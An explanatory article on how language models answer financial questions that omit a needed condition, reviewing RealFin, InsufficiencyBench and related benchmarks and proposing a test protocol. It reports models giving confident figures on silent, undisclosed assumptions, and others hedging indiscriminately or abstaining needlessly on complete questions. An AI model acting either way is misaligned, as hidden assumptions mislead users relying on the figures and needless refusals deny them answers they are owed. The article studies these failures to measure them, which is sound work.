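# How language models guess when a financial question leaves out a condition it needs, and how general-purpose and finance-specialised models compare

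## What a missing condition does to a financial question

People ask assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, what a fund has returned, how much tax they will owe on a sale, or what charge belongs in this year's accounts. These questions often leave out something the answer depends on, such as a date, a rule or a method of calculation. A model can point out the omission, or it can make an assumption and give a figure that looks finished. Researchers have started to test how often models make such assumptions without saying so, and whether extra training on financial material makes them do it less.

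A company buys a machine for 100,000 and expects to use it for five years, then sell it for 10,000, its residual value. What is the depreciation in the first year? Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against its profit in each year of use, and accountants have several ways of calculating it.

| Method | Working for year one | First-year depreciation |
|---|---|---|
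| Straight-line | (100,000 − 10,000) ÷ 5 | 18,000 |
| Sum-of-years'-digits | (100,000 − 10,000) × 5/15 | 30,000 |
| Double-declining-balance | 100,000 × 2/5 | 40,000 |

Straight-line depreciation spreads the machine's expected 90,000 loss in value evenly over its five-year life. Sum-of-years'-digits adds 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to get 15, then charges five fifteenths of the 90,000 in the first year, four fifteenths in the second, and so on. Double-declining-balance doubles the straight-line rate of one fifth and applies it each year to the remaining book value, stopping when that value reaches 10,000. The first-year charges differ by up to 22,000, and nothing in the question indicates which method to use.

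Accounting rules do not determine which depreciation method to use. IAS 16, the IFRS Foundation's standard for property, plant and equipment, lists straight-line, diminishing-balance and units-of-production depreciation among the available methods. The company selects whichever most closely reflects how it expects to use up the asset's benefits and, because this is a matter of judgement, must disclose its choice. Units of production would add a fourth figure. If the company expects the machine to make 60,000 parts over its life and it makes 6,000 in the first year, the charge for that year is 9,000.

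The table also assumes that the machine was ready for use on the first day of the accounting year, because depreciation under IAS 16 begins when an asset is available for use. If the machine had become available halfway through the year, a company that calculates depreciation by the month would charge 9,000 under the straight-line method. This matches the units-of-production figure, but for an unrelated reason.

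### What makes a question underdetermined

A question is underdetermined when its stated information is consistent with more than one answer. The missing piece, whether a fact, a rule, a method or an assumption, is a condition. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, a benchmark of exam-style finance questions from which annotators removed conditions, put the idea formally. Write the stated premises of a complete question as P₁, P₂, … Pₙ and its answer as C. The premises together entail the answer:

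P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇒ C

When a question loses a premise that its answer needs, some coherent situation must still fit all the remaining premises, so that the question makes sense, and at least two such situations must lead to different answers. In the machine question, the cost, residual value and life fit both a company that uses straight-line depreciation, for which C is 18,000, and one that uses double-declining-balance, for which C is 40,000. Dai and colleagues list depreciation method among the conditions that are candidates for removal.

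A question can be difficult without missing a condition. A full five-year schedule under double-declining-balance is harder than anything in the table, since the charges are 40,000, 24,000, 14,400, 8,640 and then only 2,960, to keep the book value from falling below the residual value. A model may well get the last charge wrong. But the schedule has one right answer, so better arithmetic would fix the error. It would not help a model find the first-year charge when the question leaves out the depreciation method.

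When a question contains a false premise, the useful reply is instead to correct it. For example, a user might ask for the first-year depreciation charge "in proportion to the revenue the machine earns, as IAS 16 allows", but IAS 16 rules out revenue-based depreciation as inappropriate. If someone asks which depreciation method a named manufacturer used last year, the question is complete and the answer is in the annual report. A model that has never seen the report lacks that fact but can get it from a search.

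Work on abstention, where a model declines to give a definite answer because it has insufficient information, makes similar distinctions. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) treats false premises, subjective questions and questions with no agreed answer as separate cases. It divides underspecification into cases where the context lacks a required detail, as with the machine, and cases where the user's aim is unclear, as when an investor asks how a fund "did" without saying what to compare it with. Both kinds are underdetermined because several answers remain possible. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also distinguishes information missing from the question from information missing from a document supplied with it. All these cases can call for abstention, but a model that handles one of them well may not handle the others well.

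Whether a missing condition makes a question underdetermined or is simply a fact to look up depends on the setting. An assistant with access to a company's accounting policies can look up the depreciation method, but the same question is underdetermined when a stranger types it into a chat window without that context. A test of this behaviour therefore has to fix what information the model can access as well as what the user types.

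### Answering without guessing

Suppose one assistant answers the machine question with "18,000" and nothing else. Another replies that the charge is 18,000 on the straight-line method and would be 40,000 on double-declining-balance. Only the first reply is an over-commitment, meaning one definite answer that the information does not justify. It uses the straight-line method as a silent default, an assumption that fills a gap without being stated in the reply.

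Straight-line is the simplest and most common method, and a user who does not mention a method probably has it in mind, so it seems fair to put 18,000 first. The reply should still include the few words "on the straight-line method", because a reader whose company uses another method cannot tell from "18,000" alone that the figure does not apply.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian mutual-fund questions from the company TIFIN, defines a failure as committing to one interpretation of an underspecified question without either establishing that interpretation or stating it. This fault is hard to catch because the resulting number can be genuine, and someone who checks it against the data will find it there.

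They also rank the acceptable responses. Applied to the machine and to one fund question, the order runs as follows.

1. Use what is already known about the user. If the company's policy is on file, compute the charge under that policy.
2. Otherwise state the basis of the answer and name the alternatives that matter. For the machine, this means a figure for each plausible method, with its label.
3. Ask a clarifying question, that is, a question back to the user for the missing condition, only when no basis for an answer exists. "What is the depreciation on our new machine?", with no cost or life given, leaves nothing to compute from.
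4. Decline when the data cannot answer. If a user wants the net money paid into a fund and the records hold only the change in its total assets, which also moves with the market, no choice of method will turn one into the other.

When the answer depends on the investor's own situation, the assistant has to gather the facts, apply the right rule to them, and check that the rule is current. India raised its tax rate on long-term equity gains in July 2024, so an otherwise correct calculation that uses the old rate gives the wrong answer for someone selling today.

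When a question leaves out a condition, it seems better for a language model to give a labelled figure for each possible reading than to ask, since the figures fit on a line and save the user a round of conversation. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, describe the rational professional response as withholding commitment until someone clarifies the missing conditions. The case for listing figures weakens as open conditions multiply, and at some point a short question is kinder to the user than a table. Three methods and two possible starting dates already make six figures. Yadav and colleagues computed five defensible answers to "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", from 13.66% to 15.67% a year, depending on the version of the fund, the period, and whether the investor paid in monthly or all at once. They list fourteen things a financial question can leave open.

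Researchers also differ in how they grade a stated assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search for material and write long reports, sorts replies into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no recognition of the gap. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, passes a reply to an underspecified question if it asks for clarification or covers several perspectives, and fails it if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer. "18,000, assuming straight-line" falls somewhere between these two criteria, because it gives a single answer but states an assumption. Two studies can therefore report different rates of guessing for identical replies.

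### When the gap is large enough to matter

Almost every question leaves something out, and an assistant that flagged every omission would be of little use. Yadav and colleagues therefore score only material conditions. A missing condition is material when changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance, the margin within which two figures count as the same.

For fund returns, they set the tolerance at 5% of the correct figure, with a minimum of half a percentage point. Applying the same 5% to the machine gives a tolerance of 900 on a charge of 18,000. Switching to sum-of-years'-digits changes the charge by 12,000, so the method is material. Uncertainty about the residual value might not be material. If the residual value is 12,000 instead of 10,000, the straight-line charge falls by 400 to 17,600, and the first-year charge under double-declining-balance does not change.

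Materiality also depends on what the user asks. If the user asks for total depreciation over the five years, the question has a single answer even though the method is missing, because every row of the table ends at 90,000.

The choice of tolerance can decide whether a missing condition counts as material. Indian mutual funds come in a Direct plan, which investors buy without a distributor, and a Regular plan, whose fees include the distributor's commission. Over the same three years, the Direct plan of HDFC Flexi Cap returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. The gap of 0.75 percentage points barely exceeds the tolerance of 0.74, and with a tolerance of 6% instead of 5%, the choice of plan would have been immaterial. Yet on an investment of one million rupees, the difference comes to about 29,300 rupees, which most investors would want to know about. Because the margin was so small,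 Yadav and colleagues scored the plan from the label in the reply, not the number. For one Mirae fund in their data, it made no material difference whether the investor had paid in monthly or all at once, so a reply that didn't mention this did not count as a failure.

### How developers make these models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the fragment that actually followed more likely. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example requests with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from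 human preferences, another model, or an automatic check against a known answer.

A general-purpose model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, is trained on material from many subjects. A finance-specialised model has had further training on financial text, questions or reasoning examples, and usually starts from another developer's general model. In a typical case, the Chinese company Du Xiaoman made XuanYuan3-70B by continuing to train Llama-3-70B, a general model with 70 billion parameters, on financial instructions. A reasoning model has been trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

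These categories overlap. Researchers at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics made Fin-R1-7B by training a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, on financial problems with reinforcement learning, so it is both a financial model and a reasoning model. Dai and colleagues count it among the financial models, but they count DianJin-R1-32B, another financial model with similar training, among the reasoning models. The average for either group depends partly on this sorting. A difference between a finance-specialised model and a general-purpose one may also come from size or the underlying model as much as from the financial training.

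### The claim about general-purpose and specialised models

Dai and colleagues tested fifteen models. In their summary, they write that general-purpose models "tend to over-commit and guess", while most finance-specialised models "fail to clearly identify missing premises".

The sentence does not establish that specialised models guess less, because over-commitment concerns the answer a model gives, while identifying a missing premise concerns the explanation that comes with it. A model can do badly on both, and it can also decline to answer without being able to name what is missing. Dai and colleagues do make the stronger claim in their conclusion, where they write that financial models "reduce blind guessing", and this is the claim that would matter to someone choosing between the two kinds. Supporting it would require evidence that specialised models decline to answer underdetermined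 questions that general-purpose models answer, while still answering the complete ones.

Calling an answer a "guess" also implies more about how the model reached it than the selected option can show. A model that picks 18,000 may have overlooked the missing method, or it may have noticed the gap and used the most common convention. Dai and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that the behaviour may look different when a model can reply in its own words.

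## Writing and scoring a test for guessing

To measure guessing, a tester needs questions with a known missing condition and a marking scheme that gives a lucky assumption less credit than a justified answer. The tester can produce the questions by careful editing. Marking is harder, because a model that assumes the right depreciation method gives the same figure as one that read the method in the question.

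### Removing a condition from an exam question

Dai and colleagues took English questions from public preparation material for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals sit, and Chinese questions from material for China's Certified Public Accountant (CPA) exams. They excluded real exam items. Two volunteers with a background in finance and some experience of AI research independently removed one or more premises from a question by hand. They then checked that each other's versions still made sense in their financial setting and no longer had a unique answer, and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no rate of agreement, so it is hard to judge how often the annotators were in doubt.

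The two checks correspond to the formal constraints on an underdetermined question, coherence and non-uniqueness. If an editor deletes a loan agreement but leaves a reference to "the limit above", the question is probably no longer coherent. Deleting the borrower's name most likely fails the non-uniqueness constraint, because the answer stays the same.

Dai and colleagues sort the removed conditions into four kinds. The questions below are simpler than their exam items, but the answer to each depends on a condition of one of these kinds.

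| Kind of condition | Question without it | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Background assumption | A company's machinery has a book value of 10 million and would fetch 4 million at auction. What is it worth in the accounts? | 10 million if the company will keep trading; about 4 million if it is closing down |
| Linking method | A share costs 60. Earnings per share were 3 last year, and the forecast for next year is 4. What is the price-earnings ratio? | 20 on past earnings; 15 on forecast earnings |
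| Contractual constraint | A failed company has 50 million left and owes 40 million each to a bank and to its bondholders. How much do the bondholders recover? | 10 million if the bank ranks first; 25 million if they rank equally |
| Governing standard | A company spends 2 million developing a product that is almost ready for sale. How much of this reduces the year's profit? | Usually all of it under US accounting rules; possibly none under IFRS, where qualifying development costs become an asset |

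RealFin's results tables break scores down by type of question and by subject, such as derivatives or tax law, but not by the kind of condition that is missing. A bank therefore can't learn from RealFin whether models overlook a missing accounting standard more often than a missing loan term.

The dataset has 2,020 questions. In English, 604 are complete and 457 have a condition removed. In Chinese, 574 are complete and 385 have a condition removed. About a quarter of the complete English questions and a third of the complete Chinese ones have no incomplete version.

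The scores rest on fewer items, and the mix of question types differs between versions. For the models that Dai and colleagues ran on their own hardware, simple calculations made up 30 of the 364 complete English questions in the breakdown by type. The published percentages imply that the Revised version had 179. Scores of 2.79% and 82.12% on simple calculations correspond to 5 and 147 right answers out of 179, and this count brings the total across the six question types to exactly the 367 Revised questions that the paper reports. Simple calculations were therefore about 8% of the complete test and 49% of the Revised one, while questions that apply knowledge to a practical case fell from 86 to 8. The dataset table lists only 79 simple calculations among the English Revised items, which makes the 179 harder to explain. A change in a model's overall accuracy between the two versions reflects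 both the missing condition and the different mix of questions.

### One bond question in three versions

Dai and colleagues illustrate the three versions with a question about a five-year bond. It gives the bond's rolldown return and asks how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) the yield must decline. The options are 10, 20, 25 and 30.

A bond's yield is the annual return implied by its price, and the price rises when the yield falls. Longer bonds usually have higher yields. After a year, a five-year bond has four years left, so it trades like other four-year bonds, at a lower yield and a higher price. The gain is called the rolldown return. An analyst can calculate the fall in yield by dividing this return by the bond's modified duration, the percentage change in price for each percentage-point change in yield.

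Suppose, for example, that the rolldown return over the year is 0.9% and the complete question states a modified duration of 3.6. The yield must then fall by 0.9 ÷ 3.6 = 0.25 percentage points, or 25 basis points.

If the question leaves out the duration, 25 is still a sensible guess, because an ordinary bond with a 4% coupon has a duration of about 3.6 when four years remain. But an analyst who uses the duration on the day of purchase, about 4.5, gets 20. A bond that repays part of its principal early might have a duration of 3.0, which gives 30. Only the option of 10 can be ruled out, because it would require a duration of 9, which is too long for a five-year bond.

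| Version | Options | Marked correct | Answers that fit the stated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Revised | 10, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 20, 25 or 30 |
| NOTA | 10, 20, none of the above, 30 | None of the above | 20, 25 or 30 |

### What a right answer means in each version

In the Original version, answer accuracy measures what exam marks usually measure. The model has everything it needs, and 25 is right.

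In the Revised version, 25 is marked correct although nothing in the question establishes it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that accuracy here depends on whether a model's assumptions match the reference answer. High accuracy can therefore reflect successful guessing, and may also reflect how conventional the removed conditions were. A model that always assumes straight-line depreciation will get the Revised machine question right if the original specified straight-line, and wrong if it specified double-declining-balance. A model that answered every Revised question with "that depends on the duration" or its equivalent would score zero.

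Tests of programming agents have the same problem. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that when a benchmark rewards only correct execution, a lucky guess at a missing requirement scores as well as asking for it.

The NOTA version removes 25 so that a model can't earn the mark by picking the familiar number. Dai and colleagues argue that "none of the above" is the rational choice whenever the premises fail to establish any of the listed options. But "none of the above" means that 10, 20 and 30 are all false, not just unestablished, and without the duration either 20 or 30 could be true. The information supports "cannot be determined", which isn't one of the options.

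This matters for the scores because a model can also reach "none of the above" by silently assuming a default. A model that assumes a duration of 3.6 calculates 25, doesn't find it among the options, and picks "none of the above". It gets full marks without detecting that the duration is missing. A model that assumes 4.5 picks 20 and gets nothing. Both have guessed, and their scores depend on whether the assumed duration matches the original question, just as in the Revised version. Dai and colleagues say that one model, CFGPT2-7B, lacks the check of comparing its calculated result with the options and choosing "none of the above" if none matches. That check is a good way to catch a wrong option list, but it has little to do with recognising an underdetermined question.

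A fall in accuracy from Revised to NOTA seems to show either that the model prefers a listed figure to "none of the above" or that the options influence which assumption it makes. The fall doesn't straightforwardly measure assumption-filling, as they suggest it does, because a model that filled the gap in the same way each time would score the same in both versions. Someone who wants to reduce silent defaults needs to know which explanation is right.

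A model could also score 100% on the NOTA version by choosing "none of the above" whenever it appears, because the phrase is used only in that version, where it replaces the reference answer and is always right. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of Korean legal reasoning, avoids this weakness. Its questions supply some statutes and ask which further one the case needs. The option "No additional legal reference" appears whether or not the supplied statutes are sufficient, but it is right only when they are. They are sufficient in 49 of the 279 questions, so always choosing that option would score poorly.

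Reasoning accuracy comes closest to what a test for guessing should measure, because it requires the explanation to name the missing condition. For the bond, "the duration is not given" would count, but "25 is not listed" would not. Dai and colleagues define this measure but do not describe how they graded the explanations. They report it only for eight models with openly available weights, on 367 English and 175 Chinese NOTA items, and not for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that represent the general-purpose group.

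A model can also detect that information is missing without being able to identify it, and a test that scores only identification will miss this. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* therefore separates recognising how much information is missing from identifying which variables are missing. In its tests, models rarely treated an underspecified problem as complete, but they underestimated how much information was missing. A model that detects gaps but can't identify them may need more knowledge of the subject, while one that never detects them may need a different instruction.

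### How the prompt limits the reply

Dai and colleagues used the same prompt, in English or Chinese, for all three versions. It tells the model it is an expert in financial problem solving, then requires a reply in a strict computer-readable format with three fields: a reason, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The answer field may contain only capital letters, and the reason field is for "a concise explanation of why these options are correct".

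A model that notices the missing condition in a Revised question can therefore decline to answer only in the explanation, and the instruction for that field is written as if some option is correct. In the paper's bond example, GPT-5.1-mini's reply to the NOTA version first says that it can't answer the question, then gives 10. The marking scheme counts this as wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model failed to notice the missing condition. If the format had allowed a free reply, the model might have stopped after saying it couldn't answer.

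Dai and colleagues write that they asked models to choose "none of the above" only when the question justified no other option. But the prompt in their appendix, which they describe as the same for all versions, does not contain this instruction. Exam candidates usually take "none of the above" to mean that the other options are wrong, so it was reasonable for a model to read it that way.

Some models replied with several letters at once, such as AB or ABCD. Dai and colleagues treat this as a degenerate response that offers no clear conclusion, and often it probably is. But for the Revised bond question, an answer of 20, 25 and 30 would list exactly the possibilities that remain. The prompt allows several letters because some exam questions have several right answers, so a reply with several letters could mean either that all of them are correct or that any one of them might be.

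Dai and colleagues found that the five finance-specialised models lost 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy when they had to use the format instead of replying freely. They also capped replies from the locally run models at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). A reasoning model that works at length may reach this limit before it gets to the missing condition or the final answer.

### Questions that lost nothing

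A test for guessing depends on its incomplete questions having no definite answer. The paper prints two samples from its condition-missing data, and both appear to have definite answers.

The question in the English sample is which structural characteristic a partnership must have to achieve pass-through taxation. The options are taxation of the entity, of the individual partners only, of both, or of neither. The reference answer is the partners only, and the reason printed beside it is the definition of pass-through taxation, under which the partners pay the tax and the partnership does not. It is hard to think of a missing fact that would change the answer.

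The Chinese sample is a multiple-choice question about a factory that processes taxable goods for a client and must collect consumption tax on them. It asks what else someone needs to know to calculate the tax, and the reference answer is whether the factory has a sale price for similar goods. The question is complete even though the calculation it describes is not, because it asks what is missing and one of the four options is right.

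If Dai and colleagues replaced the reference answer in either sample with "none of the above", that option would be literally true. A model that applied the tax rule correctly would get the mark without having to detect a missing condition. It would then score lower on reasoning accuracy for not naming a missing condition, even though the question would have none.

A third item, which they use to compare replies in English and Chinese, asks what an auditor should do on discovering a material misstatement caused by fraud. They say the missing condition is which auditing standard applies, international or American. That may be right, but they don't show that the two standards lead to different options, so they have only asserted that the item meets the non-uniqueness constraint.

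Three items are too few to show much about how common the problem is among the 842. Dai and colleagues give a GitHub address for the dataset and code. Anyone who plans to rely on the benchmark should first read a random sample of the incomplete items, try to write down two different answers for each, and remove those that yield only one.

Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer after a condition is removed. Suppose the machine question omits the depreciation method but offers 18,000, 21,000, 25,000 and 50,000. Only 18,000 matches a standard method, so a candidate who knows that exams have one right answer can infer it without being told the method. For the question to remain underdetermined, at least two of the listed options must be possible.

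Models can beat chance on multiple-choice items without seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for items from a Ukrainian judges' exam. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, while random guessing would give about 25%. For 11.8% of the items, it found the right option in all eight orders tested, which should almost never happen by luck. The same check is easy to run on a financial test, and a tester should run it before assuming that a blind guess is right one time in four.

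### When a guess pays

A marking scheme can reward guessing even when every question is sound. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > k / (1 + k)

For a blind guess among four equally likely options, p is 1/4.

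| Penalty k | Chance needed for answering to pay | Expected score of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | More than 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | More than 1/2 | −0.50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model maximises its expected score by always answering. A penalty of one third of a mark reduces the expected score of a blind guess to zero, but a model with any partial knowledge still gains by guessing. In the bond question, a model that can rule out 10 and treats the remaining options as equally likely has a one-in-three chance of being right and an expected score of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11. RealFin's scoring corresponds to the first row, with the further difficulty that models can't abstain.

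Penalties deter silent defaults less than they deter blind guesses, because defaults are usually right. Suppose 70% of people who ask the machine question without naming a method mean straight-line. At k = 1, answering "18,000" has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while abstaining scores 0. The penalty would have to exceed 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, before abstaining scored better. Whether it should be that high depends on the harm from a wrong figure, which is greater in published accounts than in a student's homework.

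This calculation assumes that a bare "18,000" can be right when the question doesn't state the method. A test for over-commitment should instead count any definite answer to an incomplete question as wrong. It can include "cannot be determined" as an option, scored like any other answer, that is right on incomplete questions and wrong on complete ones. Suppose a model assigns probability q to a question being incomplete, and would choose correctly with probability a if it were complete. A definite answer is then right with probability (1 − q)a, and "cannot be determined" is right with probability q. Both carry the same penalty when wrong, so k no longer affects the choice between them, and the model does best by picking whichever is more likely to be right. If a is 0.9 and q is 0.3, it should give a definite answer, since 0.63 is greater than 0.3. If q is 0.5, it should choose "cannot be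 determined", since 0.5 is greater than 0.45.

The list of answers can also keep an "I don't know" option worth 0. A model that can't calculate double-declining-balance depreciation should be able to choose that option without marking the question as incomplete.

### Why complete questions have to count

A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score perfectly on the incomplete questions but would be useless. Only the complete versions, where that answer is wrong, reveal the problem. The following example uses 100 pairs and three imaginary models.

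| Behaviour | Complete questions right | Incomplete questions right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a figure | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Usually tells the two apart | 80 | 70 | 50 to 70 |

On a plain average over all 200 questions, the model that always abstains scores 50% and the one that always gives a figure scores 45%. The last column gives credit only when a model answers the complete version of a question and abstains on the incomplete one, so it shows that neither model can tell the two versions apart.

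*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) builds this control into a test of legal advice. It derives 144 deficient variants from 58 complete queries and sorts what can be missing into eight categories. The queries cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. A model must recognise that something material is missing, identify it, and refrain from a premature conclusion, so a guess can't be marked correct for matching the answer to the complete query.

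The main score, F2, combines precision, the share of the elements a model names that really are missing, with recall, the share of the missing elements that it names. With P for precision and R for recall,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The F2 score weights recall more heavily than precision, on the view that missing a decisive fact is worse than asking for one too many. If ten facts are missing and a model names twenty, five of them correctly, its precision is 0.25, its recall 0.5 and its F2 about 0.42. None of the ten models in the study scored above 0.46, and median recall was 0.44. According to the study, the models either hedged indiscriminately or answered using made-up assumptions without disclosing them. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

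F2 alone would not have revealed the hedging. If each variant lacked one element and a model named all eight categories every time, its recall would be 1, its precision 1/8 and its F2 0.42, close to the best real result. The complete queries are needed to expose such a model, because it would list missing elements where there are none.

InsufficiencyBench seems to have the better design to start from when assessing a financial assistant, even though its subject is law. It tests replies in words, which is how people use these systems, and specialists judged what was material. RealFin is much larger and covers finance in two languages. The 144 variants in InsufficiencyBench carry less information than 144 unrelated questions would, because variants that share a base query also share most of their facts.

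### A protocol for testing a financial assistant

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these designs. A small team with one finance specialist could run it.

1. Collect complete questions that the model can mostly answer. If it can't compute depreciation when the method is stated, its reply when the method is absent will reveal little.

2. Remove one material condition from each and record it. *QuestBench*, a set of logic and other reasoning problems, uses cases with exactly one missing value, so the right clarifying question is known in advance. RealFin sometimes removes several conditions, which makes it unclear how many an explanation has to name.

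3. Write down two ways of filling the gap and the answer that each one gives. For the bond these might be a duration of 3.6 with 25 basis points, and 3.0 with 30. Both answers should be among the options. A second specialist who hasn't seen the original should then try to argue that only one answer is possible.

4. Make a third version by deleting something immaterial, such as the name of the bond's issuer. The answer should still be 25. A model that abstains here may be reacting to a sparse question instead of to a missing condition.

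5. Give every version the same options, in random order, including "cannot be determined from the information given". Tell the model that some questions may lack information, and provide a separate field for what is missing. Run part of the test without that warning as well, since users won't supply it.

6. Put the same questions to the model in open form, with no options, and sort the replies by hand.

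The open replies need more categories than right and wrong. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil-law consultations, analyses how three models responded when laypeople left out essential details. The models explicitly pointed out the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases and predicted the verdict directly in 34.4% to 41.3%. Another 19.7% to 32.0% of replies offered generic advice without discussing what the missing details would change. In finance, the equivalent of this generic advice would be a paragraph on the importance of choosing a suitable depreciation policy. A test that looked only for over-commitment would pass such a reply because it contains no unjustified figure, even though it doesn't tell the user what information to supply.

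| Reply | On a complete question | On an incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| A figure with no stated assumption | Right or wrong | Over-commitment |
| A figure with its assumption stated | Right or wrong | Stated assumption, counted separately |
| A figure for each plausible reading, with labels | Needless hedging | Pass |
| Names the missing condition, or asks for it | Needless abstention | Pass |
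| Abstains without naming the right condition | Needless abstention | Gap noticed but not identified |
| Generic advice | Needless abstention | Unhelpful reply |

Counting answers that state an assumption separately lets readers with different standards use the same results. A bank might accept "18,000, assuming straight-line" from an assistant used by its own accountants, but want the assistant to ask a clarifying question when the user is a customer.

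The report should give at least four numbers: the share of incomplete questions where the model over-committed, the share of complete questions where it needlessly abstained, the share of incomplete questions where it named the right condition, and the share of pairs where it got both versions right. With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes 400 pairs. If two models differ by six points on 100 pairs, the tester should look at the individual pairs where they disagree before preferring either model.

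## What general-purpose models did on incomplete exam questions

Dai and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on all three versions of RealFin's questions. In English, every model's accuracy rose when a condition was removed from the questions, then fell below its original level when "none of the above" replaced the reference answer.

| Answer accuracy (%) | English Original | English Revised | English NOTA | Chinese Original | Chinese Revised | Chinese NOTA |
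|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.59 | 89.01 | 68.23 | 80.81 | 68.45 | 30.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.99 | 88.19 | 72.38 | 73.42 | 84.80 | 48.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.81 | 89.62 | 70.11 | 69.37 | 80.46 | 37.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.55 | 86.34 | 56.87 | 81.06 | 80.00 | 36.21 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.42 | 88.83 | 59.94 | 76.32 | 92.00 | 44.85 |

Dai and colleagues published the paper in July 2026, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and the other three models from 2025.

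The English rise was smallest for GPT-5.1-mini, at 8.4 points, and largest for DeepSeek-V3, at 12.8. With roughly 365 questions in each version, chance would rarely produce a rise of even 8.4 points. Replacing the reference answer then lowered the models' scores by 16 to 29 points in English and by 36 to 47 in Chinese, where every model got fewer than half of the NOTA questions right.

### The argument that the models were guessing

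Dai and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps choosing the reference answer to a Revised question has filled in the missing condition with a common scenario from its training. On the Revised bond question, GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 basis points and gave a confidence of 85 out of 100. It explained that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be more than enough, but the question gives no price, yield or duration to calculate this from.

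As a check, the NOTA version replaces the reference answer with "none of the above". The paper argues that accuracy should hold steady after this change if the models reason only from what the question states. Accuracy fell, so the paper concludes that many of the right answers in the Revised version came from assumptions that happened to lead to the reference answer.

The bond reply is good evidence that the model filled in a default without saying so. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because models may be reluctant to choose "none of the above". A tester needs four scores to separate that reluctance from the effect of a missing condition, and RealFin has three.

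| | Reference answer listed | "None of the above" in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | Original (O) | Not tested (M) |
| Incomplete question | Revised (R) | NOTA (N) |

The part of the fall that belongs to the missing condition is then

(R − N) − (O − M)

For DeepSeek-V3 in English, R − N is 29.5 points. If the same replacement in complete questions also lowered the model's score by 29 points, the missing condition would explain almost none of that difference. If the score fell by only 5 points, about 24 points would remain unexplained.

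### The same replacement in complete questions

Researchers have run this control in other subjects. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 complete medical exam questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. All six models did worse on the altered versions, by 9 to 38 points, even though the questions had lost no information.

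In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the above" in questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and ran 28 models on them. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, the average was 67.4%, so most of the drop comes from having to choose the phrase, not from seeing it. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests small open models on many kinds of edited question, also reports that replacing the right option with "None of these" hurt accuracy more than any other change.

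Three models that Dai and colleagues tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also appear in the medical study or the MMLU study.

| Model | Fall on incomplete English finance questions (points) | Fall on complete questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 25.1 (MMLU) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 | 26.5 or 33.8 (medicine) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9 | 8.8 (medicine) |

Claude has two figures because the text and the table in the paper by Bedi and colleagues differ on which model had which fall. The sample is small, and the margin of error for DeepSeek-R1 runs from about 3 to 19 points. Still, two of the three models lost more on complete questions than on incomplete ones, so there is little sign that the missing condition made the fall bigger.

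Newer models behave similarly. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from complete mathematics questions and told models to reply ABSTAIN if no listed option was valid. GPT-5 had answered 98.3% of the questions correctly but abstained on only 88.4% after the deletion. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%. On a mix of other subjects, GPT-5-mini had answered 94.0% correctly but abstained on only 53.5%. Even on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run, it chose a wrong option 42% of the time, so not knowing the answer can't be the main reason it failed to abstain.

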